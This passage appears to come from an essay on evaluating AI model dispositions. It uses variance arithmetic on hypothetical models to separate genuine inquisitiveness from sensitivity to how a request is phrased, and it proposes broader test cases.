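The two phrasings move model A only 2 points above or below its average, which contributes $2^2 = 4$ to the variation. The task accounts for the other 1306 out of 1310, or 99.7%. For model B, the task contributes 2.5 and the phrasing contributes $34^2 = 1156$, so the phrasing accounts for 99.8%.

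Model A's pattern is evidence of inquisitiveness as a trait. It asks questions when a table or contract contains something to ask about, and the tone of the request makes little difference. With a hundred runs per phrasing, the four-point differences between phrasings could easily be chance. Model B's disposition is also stable, but it is to be chatty with chatty users. If all its users wrote tersely, its average would fall from 40% to 6%, even though their tables would be just as odd.

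A third model might ask a question in 40% of its replies to every task, in either phrasing. It would show no sign of curiosity, like the model that queries a cell in nearly every table, yet it would score best of the three in studies that treat all variation as inconsistency. Some real models may be too uniform in this way. *Personas Are Not People* reports that the research on Reddit users also tested models with personas in their prompts, and found that the models didn't reproduce the changes that context produces in people.

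Phrasing isn't always trivial. "Do this" may mean that the user is in a hurry, and a considerate model would then hold back some of its questions. This doesn't explain model B's behaviour, since it also asks chatty users about lists that raise no questions. But if model A's rate for the missing Tuesdays fell from 82% to 50% when the request was terse, we might call that tact, particularly if it still asked about gaps that would make the total wrong.

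Four tasks aren't enough to show a broad trait. Model A might have learned to ask only about gaps in tables and odd clauses in contracts. We could test this by adding cases unlike those two, such as a bird description with an impossible wingspan, a recipe that lists eggs but never uses them, and a ward named after a racehorse. If model A also asked about most of these, but not about ordinary bird descriptions and recipes, its disposition would be about as broad as we expect a curious person's to be.
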